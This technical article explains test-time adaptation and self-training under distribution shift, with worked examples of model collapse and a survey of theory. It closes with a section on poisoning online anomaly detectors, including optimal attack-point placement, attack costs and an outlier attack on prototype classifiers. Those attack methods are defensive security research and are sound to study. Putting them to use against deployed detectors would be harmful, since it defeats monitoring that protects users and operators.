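# Updating Deployed Models from Unlabelled Inputs When the Data Shift

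## How a deployed model can learn from unlabelled inputs

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph by species, an email as spam or not spam, or a chat message as harmful or harmless. Engineers train it on examples with correct labels, then deploy it on production inputs, which come from real use and have no labels. Most operators freeze the model when they deploy it. When the inputs later change, because cameras age, users change their vocabulary or a hospital buys a different scanner, the frozen model makes more mistakes than it did in testing.

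New labels would help recover much of the lost performance, but they cost money and often arrive late or never, while the production inputs are free. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model during use from those unlabelled inputs alone. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers on it.

An unlabelled input comes with no correct answer to learn from, so most methods use a trained model's guesses as labels. This can work because most of the guesses are right. How well a guess serves as a label depends on where it comes from.

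### Features and class representations

A neural network classifies in two steps. The layers before the last one turn the input into a feature, a vector of numbers. The last layer then uses one row of weights per class to compute a score for each class from the feature. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) writes the score of class c as w_c · h + b_c, where h is the feature, w_c is the weight row for the class and b_c is a constant. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

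There is a plainer way to do it. Take the labelled examples of a class, average their features, and call the average the prototype of that class. A new input gets the class whose prototype lies nearest. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built classifiers like this for problems with only a handful of examples per class, and they showed that the plain way is a special case of the usual one. Expand the squared distance between a feature h and a prototype c:

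−|h − c|² = −|h|² + 2c · h − |c|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. Dropping it leaves a linear score with weight row 2c and constant −|c|². For example, with one-dimensional features and prototypes at 0 and 10, the scores are 0 and 20h − 100, so the second class scores higher when h exceeds 5, the midpoint.

More surprisingly, a trained last layer can also come to resemble a set of prototypes. Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image network on seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. The rows of the last layer's weights lined up with the class averages, up to a change of scale, and the networks' decisions approached choosing the class with the nearest average. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) calls the effect well documented. Networks approach this limit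 under favourable conditions (classes of equal size, very long training), and a last layer fitted afterwards to a frozen network need not show the same pattern. Still, the effect is a decent reason to think of a last layer as if it held prototypes.

A class representation is whatever stands for a class in feature space. It may be a prototype, a weight row or a set of stored features, and it can also come from text. CLIP, for example, maps images and captions into one shared space. It can classify a photograph without any labelled photographs of the classes by comparing the image's feature with the feature of a short phrase that names each class.

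### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) factor the joint probability of an input x and its label y as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), and classify shifts by which factor changed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but a cyclist in them should still be labelled as a cyclist.

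Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), does not. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives the example of diagnosis, where diseases become more or less common but their symptoms stay the same. Unlabelled inputs are quite informative here, because a model that has learned how each disease presents can estimate the new proportions from the mix of inputs and correct for them.

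When COVID-19 arrives, the correction fails because it has to divide the patients among the old diseases. The arrival of a new class is a separate problem, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls semantic shift. Usage varies, and the safety-assurance paper counts new classes as label shift, but it is clearer to use "label shift" only for changes in the proportions of existing classes.

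The correct labels can also change while the inputs look exactly as before, which is called concept shift. No method that uses only the inputs can detect this.

Real shifts tend to mix these types. Garg and colleagues point out that most theory of covariate shift requires new inputs to fall within the range that the training data covered. For a model trained on daytime images, a night-time image falls outside that range. In the harder setting where old classes shift and new ones appear, they conclude that without further assumptions the known impossibility results "condemn us to guesswork". Every method of test-time adaptation makes such assumptions, explicitly or implicitly.

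### Guesses as labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were the correct label. It can be hard (one class) or soft (a probability for each class). Self-training means updating a model on its own pseudo-labels. *TeST* (2022) describes the typical arrangement, in which a teacher model learns from real labels and then labels new data, and a student model learns from the teacher's predictions without ever seeing a real label. In a deployed system, the teacher and student are usually successive versions of one model. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) sets out a scheme in which the current version labels an incoming batch and is trained on those labels, and the updated version then gives the final answers for the batch.

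Some of the pseudo-labels will be wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) treats this as inevitable and groups the remedies into cleaning up the pseudo-labels, discarding the doubtful ones, and training with a loss that tolerates mistakes. All three use information the model already has. For instance, a method can clean up a label by checking it against the labels of neighbouring inputs.

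Self-training as described here is inductive, meaning that it produces a general rule that handles each input separately. A transductive method skips the general rule and predicts the labels of a particular set of test inputs together. Vladimir Vapnik, who brought the term into computer science in the 1990s, argued against solving a more general problem as a step towards the answer one needs. If a batch of unlabelled inputs falls into two clear clumps, a transductive method can use the gap between them to separate the classes, even when the training examples alone would have put the dividing line somewhere else. The drawback is that the predictions depend on one another, so adding one input to the batch may change the label of another.

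Test-time adaptation overlaps with both. A method counts as test-time adaptation if test inputs change part of the system and later predictions use the changed part. Niu and colleagues call this part the writable state, and it may be the network's weights, a few statistics inside the network, or an external store of prototypes. Some methods reset the state after every input or batch. Others carry it forward indefinitely, so both useful adjustments and mistakes can accumulate.

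### The prototype update

The simplest version changes only the prototypes. An input arrives, the network computes its feature z, and the nearest prototype c supplies the pseudo-label. That prototype then moves a little towards the feature:

c' = (1 − a)c + az

Here c' is the new prototype and a, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. The other classes' prototypes do not change. When inputs come in batches, z is the average of the features of the inputs that received the label.

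Repeated updates make the prototype a running average in which older evidence counts for less. After n updates, the prototype from training has a weight of (1 − a)ⁿ. With a = 0.1, that weight is 35% after ten updates and under 1% after 44. The labelled data, the only part of the process that a human checked, therefore soon has almost no direct effect on the prototype's position. Its remaining influence comes through the pseudo-labels it helped to produce.

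Hoang and colleagues use exactly this rule, for two classes on a line, to study how adapting models break down. A modified version is also used in practice. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every input moves every class's prototype, and the step is larger when the model is more confident in that class. The method also keeps using CLIP's original text features as an anchor. It raised CLIP's average accuracy on ten image datasets from 65.64% to 69.38%.

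### Two shifts on a line

Suppose features are single numbers. Class A's prototype is at 0, class B's is at 10, and the boundary between them is at 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each class's inputs lie close to its centre and that each batch the model updates on has equal numbers of A and B.

Now every input shifts by +3. A's inputs land at 3, still below the boundary, and B's land at 13, above it, so all the pseudo-labels are right. With a = 0.1, A's prototype moves to 0.3 after one batch and to about 1.95 after ten. The prototypes eventually settle at 3 and 13, with the boundary at 8.

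A frozen model would also have labelled these inputs correctly, but the update restored the margin for error. After the shift, A's inputs were only 2 units from the old boundary, so the frozen model would have mislabelled any that strayed more than 2 units towards it. The new boundary is 5 units from each class, as in training. If the inputs shift by another 3 units, the adapted model will again label them correctly, which is why a gradual shift is much easier to handle than a sudden one.

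In the other case, every input shifts by +6 at once. B's inputs land at 16 and get the right label. A's inputs land at 6, on the wrong side of the boundary, so the model labels them B too. Nothing receives the label A, so A's prototype stays at 0. B's prototype moves towards the average of all the inputs, (6 + 16)/2 = 11, which is where the boundary should now be. The boundary ends up at 5.5 instead, so A's inputs at 6 stay mislabelled however many more batches arrive.

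The same thing happens for any sudden shift s above 5, not just 6. B's prototype settles at s + 5, which puts the boundary at (s + 5)/2. This is less than s, so A's inputs never cross back to A's side.

Hoang and colleagues call this end state collapse, meaning that the model stops predicting a class that is still present in the data. In their analysis, too, the surviving class spreads to cover the whole distribution, with its centre at the overall average. They consider a collapsed model recoverable only by resetting it to its original parameters.

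This result depends on the classes being equal in size, though. If 70% of the inputs belonged to B, its prototype would move toward 13 instead of 11. Once it passed 12, the boundary would pass 6, and the model would label A's inputs correctly again. Both prototypes would then move to their correct positions, 6 and 16. The same would happen with any share for B above 60%. Whether this model recovers or fails permanently depends on the mix of classes in the traffic, which its operators don't control.

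The example raises three questions. The first is when pseudo-labels are accurate enough for the update to help. In the example, where inputs lie on a line, a sudden shift must stay below 5. Real features are more spread out, so some pseudo-labels are wrong from the start, and the correct ones have to outweigh them. *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) cites a proof that self-training on hard labels can learn a good classifier if the shift is mild and unlabelled data are unlimited. Niu and colleagues reviewed the theory in 2026 and found guarantees only for particular methods under particular conditions.

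Another question is whether the model can tell when its pseudo-labels are wrong. Its confidence is a poor guide. If it turns squared distances into probabilities as Snell and colleagues do, it gives an A input at 6 the label B with a probability above 99.99999%, and still about 99.998% after the update moves B's prototype to 11. A different scale for the line could make these probabilities less extreme, but the model would still choose B. The disappearance of class A from the predictions seems a better warning sign, but A inputs might really have stopped arriving. Two clumps of inputs at 6 and 16 are equally consistent with both classes having moved by 6 and with A having vanished, B having moved, and a new class having appeared at 6. A transductive method that put its boundary at 11, halfway between the clumps, would be right in the first case but would mislabel the entire new class in the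 second.

Finally, an adapting model trains on every input it receives, so a hostile sender can choose inputs to influence its updates. Data shifts caused by darkness or worn-out cameras involve no such deliberate choice.

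## Early self-training and the theory of when it works

Engineers were training machines on their own guesses decades before deep networks. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analyzes a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that appears at random. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder calculated that a machine trained on its own output instead never becomes the best detector, but performs almost as well in any practical case.

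That result covers one simple machine, and the effect of self-training depends heavily on the underlying learning method. The 2006 textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning*, edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, describes a case where self-training has no effect. If training only minimises the number of mistakes, retraining leaves the classifier unchanged, because it makes no mistakes on labels it produced itself. A method that also keeps its boundary far from the data will push the boundary away from the unlabelled inputs, which can improve or worsen the classifier.

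### Seeds, second opinions and pseudo-labels

Thirty years after Scudder, David Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) applied the idea to words with two meanings. For "plant" he had 7,538 unlabelled examples. He picked two seed words, "life" for the living thing and "manufacturing" for the factory, and labelled the 188 examples that contained one of them. From these, his program learned which other nearby words indicate each meaning. It then labelled more examples where it was confident enough, relearned these cues from the larger set, and repeated both steps until the set stopped changing.

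On 12 such words, the program got 96.5% right, compared with 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled text. The comparison slightly favours self-training, because only the self-trained version used the fact that a word nearly always keeps one meaning within a document. Without using that fact, its best score was 95.5%, still high for a method that needed almost no labels.

Yarowsky's self-training algorithm needed good seeds. With only two seed words for "sake" (benefit or drink), its accuracy was 59.6%, below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common meaning. Seeds from a dictionary definition raised accuracy to 95.8%. The algorithm removed labels from examples when later evidence contradicted them, which undid most early mistakes. But Yarowsky warned that some misleading words "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class". To counter this, the algorithm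 widened the span of text it used and randomly varied its confidence threshold.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, trained two classifiers to find course home pages among 1,051 university web pages. One used the words on the page, and the other used the words in links that pointed to it. They started with 12 labelled pages. In each round, each classifier labelled the few pages it was surest of, and both then trained on the enlarged set. After 30 rounds, the combined error rate was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% after training on the 12 labelled pages alone. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

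Blum and Mitchell also proved that co-training works when, within each class, the words on a page are statistically independent of the words in its links. Under that condition, one classifier's mistakes are random noise to the other, and they average out over enough examples. But a classifier that learns from its own guesses tends to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of input, so more data of that kind repeats the mistakes instead of cancelling them.

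Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought self-training to deep networks in a very simple form. The network trains on hard pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images and recomputes them at every update. The training loss is

L = (average loss on labelled images) + α × (average loss on pseudo-labelled images)

The weight α starts at zero and rises slowly to 3, so the pseudo-labels affect training only after the network has learned something from the real labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adding pseudo-labels cut the error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled images. With 3,000 labelled images the improvement was smaller, from 3.72% to 2.80%.

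Lee's loss included the labelled images throughout training, and they would have corrected the network if the pseudo-labels had started to make it less accurate. Test-time adaptation has no labelled data to provide this correction.

### The transductive support vector machine

Vapnik's transductive support vector machine (SVM) applies his principle that one should not solve a more general problem than the task requires. An ordinary SVM chooses the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest labelled examples. The transductive version also treats the labels of the test inputs as unknowns, and chooses labels and boundary together so that the margin is wide for all the inputs. Write the classifier's score as f(x) = w · x + b, and let the labels y be +1 and −1. The transductive SVM then minimises

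½|w|² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)) + C* Σ max(0, 1 − |f(x)|)

where the first sum runs over labelled examples and the second over unlabelled inputs. Smaller weights w mean a wider margin, and C and C* set how much each violation of it costs. The second sum has |f(x)| in place of y f(x) because the cheapest label for an unlabelled input is always the one for the side it is already on. An unlabelled input therefore costs something only when it lies close to the boundary, whichever side that is.

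With one labelled example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10, an ordinary SVM puts the boundary at 5. Suppose unlabelled inputs fill the stretches from 0 to 6 and from 9 to 12, with none in between. The widest gap separating the two labelled examples then runs from 6 to 9, so a transductive SVM puts the boundary at 7.5. If each stretch is one class, this boundary correctly classifies the inputs between 5 and 6, which the ordinary SVM would assign to class B.

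Finding the best solution is hard because 1,000 unlabelled inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of labels. The textbook's standard procedure is a careful form of self-training. It trains an SVM on the labelled examples, labels the rest with its predictions, retrains on everything, and repeats this while slowly raising the weight of the unlabelled inputs. Weston, Bottou and colleagues later avoided the combinatorial search by splitting the objective into a convex and a concave part. Their method replaces the concave part with a linear approximation, solves the resulting easier problem, and repeats. This made transductive SVMs practical on much larger problems.

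It is doubtful that Vapnik's principle explains the gains. A transductive method might beat an ordinary one because it solves an easier problem, or because it uses extra data. *Semi-Supervised Learning* reports ample evidence that the extra data helps, but none that isolates the effect of the principle. In the book's benchmark, transductive methods had no systematic advantage over other methods that used unlabelled inputs.

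### Why clusters matter

Unlabelled inputs carry information about p(x), the distribution of inputs, but a classifier needs p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Unlabelled data can only help if the two are related. Most methods rely on the cluster assumption that inputs in the same cluster usually belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through a region where inputs are sparse, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In the textbook's example of the digits 0 and 1, an image on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

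The cluster assumption allows a class to have several clusters, as long as no cluster mixes classes. When it holds, labels are needed mainly to identify which class each cluster belongs to. Castelli and Cover showed in 1995 that if unlabelled data are unlimited and the mixture can be separated into classes in only one way, the error falls exponentially fast towards its minimum as labelled examples are added.

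Lee's pseudo-labels depend on the same assumption. Training on them pushes each prediction towards certainty, which moves the decision boundary away from dense regions. In Lee's experiment with 600 labelled digits, the average entropy of predictions on unlabelled images fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Later methods for deep networks minimise this entropy directly.

If the assumption is false, moving the boundary towards a gap in the data does harm. Suppose everything below 5 belongs to class A and everything above 5 to class B, with labelled examples at 2 and 8 and unlabelled inputs spread evenly over two stretches, from 0 to 3 and from 4 to 9. An ordinary SVM uses only the labelled examples and puts the boundary at 5, which is correct. A transductive SVM that gives the unlabelled inputs enough weight moves the boundary into the gap, to 3.5, and mislabels every input between 4 and 5, an eighth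 of the total. More unlabelled data would not correct this, because it would only make the gap clearer.

*Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman et al., 2003) analysed a related failure in mixture models, which assume a shape for each class, such as a bell curve, and fit these shapes to the data. It showed that unlabelled data can raise a mixture model's error even where more labelled data would lower it. Fitting to unlabelled data favours the shapes that best describe the inputs, and when the assumed shapes are wrong, these may not be the ones that best separate the classes.

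*The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) proves that, for a large family of linear classifiers, no method can be guaranteed to use unlabelled data where they help and ignore them otherwise. The family includes classifiers trained with the logistic loss or the SVM's loss, which never penalise a prediction for being too confidently right. For some losses that do, such as the squared loss, a safe improvement is possible. But "safe" refers to the training loss, and a lower loss does not always mean fewer mistakes.

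The entrenched words in Yarowsky's program are an early example of what researchers now call confirmation bias. A self-trained model tends to keep its own mistakes, and often strengthens them, because it trains on them as if they were correct. The collapse after the +6 shift in the two-class example is a stark case of this bias.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Most of this early work assumed that the labelled and unlabelled inputs came from the same distribution. A shift breaks this assumption, and even a good method can then fail. For example, if a transductive SVM were given old examples at 0 and 10 and shifted clumps at 6 and 16, the widest gap between the old examples would run from 0 to 6. The SVM would put its boundary at 3 and label all the new inputs B.

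Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard bound on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. A domain here is a distribution of inputs with their correct labels. The source domain S supplies the training data, and the target domain T is where the classifier is used. For any classifier h in a chosen family,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

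The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways this family of classifiers can detect. Two classifiers from the family may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and ½ d is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, which is the one in the family with the smallest sum of source error and target error.

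In the two-class example, the natural family is all boundaries with A below and B above. Two boundaries disagree only on the inputs between them. After the +6 shift, boundaries at 5 and 7 disagree on half of the new inputs and none of the old ones, and no pair shows a larger difference, so ½ d is 0.5. A boundary at 8 classifies both the old and the new data perfectly, so λ is 0. The original boundary at 5 had no source error, so the bound limits its target error to 50%, which equals its actual target error. For the +3 shift, all three terms are the same, but the actual target error is zero. The bound therefore holds in both cases but doesn't distinguish the harmless shift from the harmful one.

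The main difficulty is that λ cannot be measured without labels from the target domain. Suppose the new clumps are again at 6 and 16, but with B at 6 and A at 16. The unlabelled inputs are identical to those from the +6 shift, but no boundary in the family gets both the old and new data right, so λ is 0.5 instead of 0. This also limits methods that retrain a network until source and target features look alike. They shrink the divergence, but they can do so by matching A's new inputs to B's old ones, which raises λ without any visible sign.

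*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift, where the correct label of each input stays fixed, isn't enough to get rid of λ. Learning can still fail if the divergence is large or if no classifier does well on both domains.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that adaptation can require a huge number of examples even when the shift looks mild. Suppose there are N possible inputs, equally common in the source domain, half labelled A and half B with no pattern to which is which. Only one of the classes occurs in the target domain, and the learner has to find out which. Each input keeps its label, none becomes more than twice as common, and there are only two possible answers. But the learner can tell which answer is right only if a target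 input also appeared among the labelled source examples. As in the birthday problem, such a match is unlikely until the two samples together contain roughly √N inputs, which is 2³⁹² for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels.

Similar real images tend to have the same label. Ben-David and Urner's hardness result rules out a guarantee that works without such structure, but they also describe settings in which large unlabelled target samples provably help.

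### Small steps instead of one jump

A gradual shift supplies some of the missing structure. In the two-class example, the model adapted to a shift of +3 by moving its boundary from 5 to 8. A second shift of +3 takes the inputs to 6 and 16. The model failed on these same positions when the inputs reached them in one jump, but now 6 is below the boundary, so the model labels all the inputs correctly and the boundary moves to 11.

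The model needs time between the two shifts. With a step size of a = 0.1, the boundary has only reached 5.81 after three batches. If the second shift came then, the model would label A's inputs at 6 as B. A's prototype would stay at 0.81 and B's would settle at 11, leaving the boundary at 5.91, still below 6. After four batches the boundary is at 6.03, so the model would label A's inputs correctly after the second shift. Under a steady drift of v units per batch, the prototypes end up trailing the data by v/a. The labels stay right as long as v/a is below 5, so this model can follow a drift of just under 0.5 units per batch over any distance.

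Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Their procedure starts from a classifier trained on labelled source data. At each of T steps it pseudo-labels a fresh set of n unlabelled inputs and trains a new classifier on those labels. They make four main assumptions:

- At every step, some linear classifier in the family separates the two classes well. It may be a different one each time.
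- Between steps, no input in either class has to move further than a distance ρ to turn the old distribution of that class into the new one. This ρ must be smaller than the margin, which is 1/R if R is the largest allowed size of the weights.
- The class proportions stay the same.
- The inputs are not too large on average.

With unlimited data, one step of self-training then multiplies the loss by at most β = 2/(1 − ρR) and adds a small term for the error that even the best classifier would make. Over T steps, the bound on the final loss is β^(T+1) times the starting loss, plus a finite-sample term that shrinks as 1/√n.

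The bound grows very fast. If each shift is a tenth of the margin, β is about 2.2. A classifier that starts with a loss of 1% then has a bound of 54% after four steps and more than 100% after five. Kumar and colleagues show that the loss itself can also grow exponentially. They construct a sequence of shifts in which it can double every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data, and a starting loss of 1% becomes at least 32% after 12 steps. If the starting loss is zero and the classes stay perfectly separable, there is no initial error to compound and the loss remains zero, as in the two-class example.

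The growth can be avoided under stronger assumptions about the data. They prove that an idealised form of gradual self-training recovers the best classifier at every step if each class is a round bell curve, the shifts are small enough and the first classifier is close to the best one. The two classes must stay further apart than the distance they move, since otherwise the unlabelled data could look the same whether the classes had stayed still or swapped places. They also subtract the overall average from the data before each step. In the two-class example, that subtraction alone would undo a +6 jump, provided the classes were equally common.

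Kumar and colleagues tested the procedure on three datasets. One was synthetic, with two bell-shaped classes whose centres and spreads changed over time. Another was MNIST with digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, with labels only for rotations below 5 degrees. The last was a collection of American high school portraits, to be classified by gender. Its labelled photos were from 1905 to 1935, and the target photos were from 1969 to 1973. The accuracies on the target data were:

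| Method | Synthetic | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training, in order | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On the rotated digits, accuracy was 38.0% with pooling and 87.9% with the gradual method. Both methods used the same intermediate images, so the difference comes from using them in order. On the portraits, the gain was smaller, and accuracy remained well below the 98% the network achieved on photos from the period it was trained on.

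Gradual self-training needs the individual inputs to change in small steps, even if the overall mix changes slowly. In another experiment, every digit was rotated either by less than 5 degrees or by 55 to 60 degrees, and the share of strongly rotated digits rose by a twentieth at each step. The overall mix changed slowly, but each affected image made the whole jump at once. Gradual self-training scored 33.5%, no better than going straight to the target. The same would happen on the line if a slowly growing share of the inputs moved by +6. Drift in real traffic can take either form. Sensors age gradually, while a new style of jailbreak prompt (a request worded to get round a language model's safety rules) may look quite unlike the old ones from the start.

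Regularisation and hard labels also mattered. Regularisation constrains the network and so helps it keep a margin. Without it, the network can lower the loss on its own pseudo-labels by scaling up all its weights, which changes none of its predictions. Turning regularisation off cut accuracy on the rotated digits from 83.8% to 45.8%. More data did not make up for this loss, as it largely would in ordinary training. In a variant of the test, the unregularised network scored about 55% with either 2,000 or 20,000 images. Hard labels mattered because a network trained towards its own exact probabilities, or soft labels, already matches them, so nothing pushes it to change. Soft labels gave 44.1% on the same digits.

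### Later theory

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) replaced the exponential bound with one that adds errors up. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

target error ≤ source error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where Δ is the average distance between successive domains, so that TΔ is the total length of the path. It requires a kind of smoothness, in that a small change to an input can only change the loss a little. The bound also implies a best number of steps. With too few, the intermediate domains may not trace a short path from source to target, and with too many, sampling errors pile up.

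The additive bound is a large improvement in theory. It limits how fast errors can build up along a smooth path, but it doesn't show that updating a model is better than leaving it alone. The analysis defines self-training as training a new classifier to match the old one's output, and treats hard labels as a modification of that scheme. As Kumar and colleagues pointed out, a classifier already matches its own soft outputs. The bound therefore also covers a model that never changes.

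The advice to use hard labels is also not universal, and which labels work better evidently depends on the loss. The 2022 study of hard and conjugate pseudo-labels, which Niu and colleagues cite in their 2026 survey, analysed a problem with bell-shaped classes using the squared loss. It found that hard pseudo-labels failed, while soft labels derived from the training loss came arbitrarily close to the best classifier.

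Recent theory has moved closer to deployment conditions. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a measure called recovery complexity and attributes the limits of adaptation to the shift itself, the imperfect signals that stand in for labels, and dependence between successive inputs. Kumar and colleagues had excluded the last of these by assuming independent samples and fixed class proportions at every step. But real inputs often arrive in runs. Suppose that in the two-class example only B inputs arrive for a while as the data slowly drift upwards. B's prototype follows them but A's does not move, so the boundary moves at only half the speed of the data. If the data have drifted by more than 10 units when A inputs return, the model will label them all B, even though each step was small enough for it to follow.

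## Poisoned anomaly detectors and face templates, 2006 to 2021

A gradual shift in inputs can change a self-trained model a great deal, and an attacker can produce such a shift on purpose. Poisoning means submitting inputs chosen to make a model's update harmful. About a decade before deep networks began to adapt at test time, security researchers worked out how far poisoning can move a simple detector.

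Research on poisoned anomaly detectors grew out of an email virus filter that Blaine Nelson and colleagues built at Berkeley in the mid-2000s. The filter learned what normal outgoing mail looked like and quarantined computers whose mail looked infected. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that they never considered that their training data might contain malicious examples. He took up the problem in his master's thesis and in a 2006 paper with Anthony Joseph. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the thesis and the paper with the first analysis.

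### A ball with a moving centre

Nelson and Joseph replaced the email filter with a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. It stores the average c of n normal points, accepts any new point within a distance r of c, and flags everything else as an anomaly. It then updates c to include each accepted point. This is self-training with a single class, where c is the prototype and "normal" is the pseudo-label.

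The attacker has a malicious input, such as an infected email, that lies outside the ball. The attacker can't reach the stored data, but anyone can send new points, and enough of them might move the ball until it covers the malicious input. Nelson and Joseph assume a strong attacker, one who knows the model's current parameters (a white-box attacker) and supplies all the traffic once the attack has begun. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010, final version 2012), Kloft and Laskov consider it realistic for an attacker to have such knowledge, because someone who can watch the same traffic as the detector can estimate the ball's centre.

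The attacker's best point lies on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the malicious input. Any point that the detector accepts can be written as c + b, where b is no longer than r. If the average covers m points, including the new one, the new point moves the centre by b/m. Let u be the unit vector from the original centre towards the malicious input. The centre's progress in that direction is (b · u)/m, which is largest when b = ru. The attacker gains nothing by planning ahead, because the size of the next step doesn't depend on how far the centre has already moved.

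Let D be the displacement of the centre, measured in radii. Each attack point adds 1/m to it. A detector with unlimited memory averages over n + 1 points after the first attack point, n + 2 after the next, and so on, so after i attack points

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

To move the centre by D, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance.

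Kloft and Laskov asked what happens when the detector forgets. In their simplest version, the average always counts as n points, however many have arrived:

c' = (1 − 1/n)c + x/n

This is the prototype update with a step size of a = 1/n. Every attack point now adds the same 1/n, so D = i/n, and the attacker's cost grows only in proportion to the distance. For n = 1,000, the approximate number of attack points is:

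| Distance to move the centre | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Memory makes a very large difference when the target is far outside the ball but hardly any when it is just outside, because the average has not yet accumulated enough points for each new one to have much less effect.

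Forgetting old data helps a detector adapt but makes it less secure. Suppose that honest traffic shifts only a short way, so that all of it still falls inside the ball. With a fixed window of 1,000 points, the centre covers 90% of the distance after about 2,300 inputs. With unlimited memory, it needs 9,000 inputs if it starts from 1,000 stored points and 900,000 if it starts from 100,000. Nelson acknowledged this drawback of his result, noting that a detector that keeps all its data becomes less able to follow ordinary changes as the data accumulate.

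Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point nearest to each new one. In simulations, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points sent, even though an attack point could only push out a similar point. With many dimensions, progress was faster than against the plain fixed window, although on real web traffic it was about half as fast.

Retraining less often slows the attacker, because all the points sent between two updates must fit inside the same ball. Nelson showed that with T updates and unlimited memory, the number of points needed to move the ball D radii rises to at least n((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1). For n = 1,000 and a distance of 2 radii, that is about 8,300 points with ten updates and 15,000 with four. But a detector that updates only four times also adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

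All of these results depend on the radius, which limits how far a single point can move the model. A classifier that picks the nearest prototype has no such limit. In the two-class example, with prototypes at 0 and 10 and a = 0.1, an attacker could send one input at −1,000. The model would label it A and move A's prototype to −100. The boundary would move from 5 to −45, and every ordinary A input would be labelled B. Limiting how far an input can be from a prototype and still update it, or limiting the length of feature vectors, removes this particular weakness.

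### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

A real attacker usually shares the channel with ordinary users. Kloft and Laskov therefore assumed that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability v and is otherwise benign, meaning it comes unaltered from an ordinary user. The detector has a fixed window of n points.

An attack point still pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii. A benign point lands, on average, at the original centre, so once the centre has moved D radii, a benign point pulls it back by D/n. The expected change per input is

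(v − (1 − v)D)/n

This is zero when D = v/(1 − v), so the expected displacement rises towards that value and never passes it. With 5% of the traffic, an attacker can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it 2 radii would take more than two thirds of the traffic.

This ceiling does not depend on the window size n, which only affects how quickly the centre approaches the ceiling and how much it fluctuates around its average position. With n = 1,000 and an attacker supplying 5% of inputs, the centre gets halfway to the ceiling in about 730 inputs, fewer than 40 of them from the attacker.

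The proof assumes that benign traffic does not drift from where it was centred when the attack began. It also assumes that every benign point lies within r of that original centre, and that the detector keeps accepting these points wherever the ball moves. Kloft and Laskov call the last assumption artificial. In reality, the detector rejects benign points on the far side as the ball moves away from them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attacker progresses faster.

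Their remedy is a limit on false alarms. If the detector starts to reject more than a share α of benign points, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. For benign points spread symmetrically around the original centre, the ceiling then becomes

D ≤ (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

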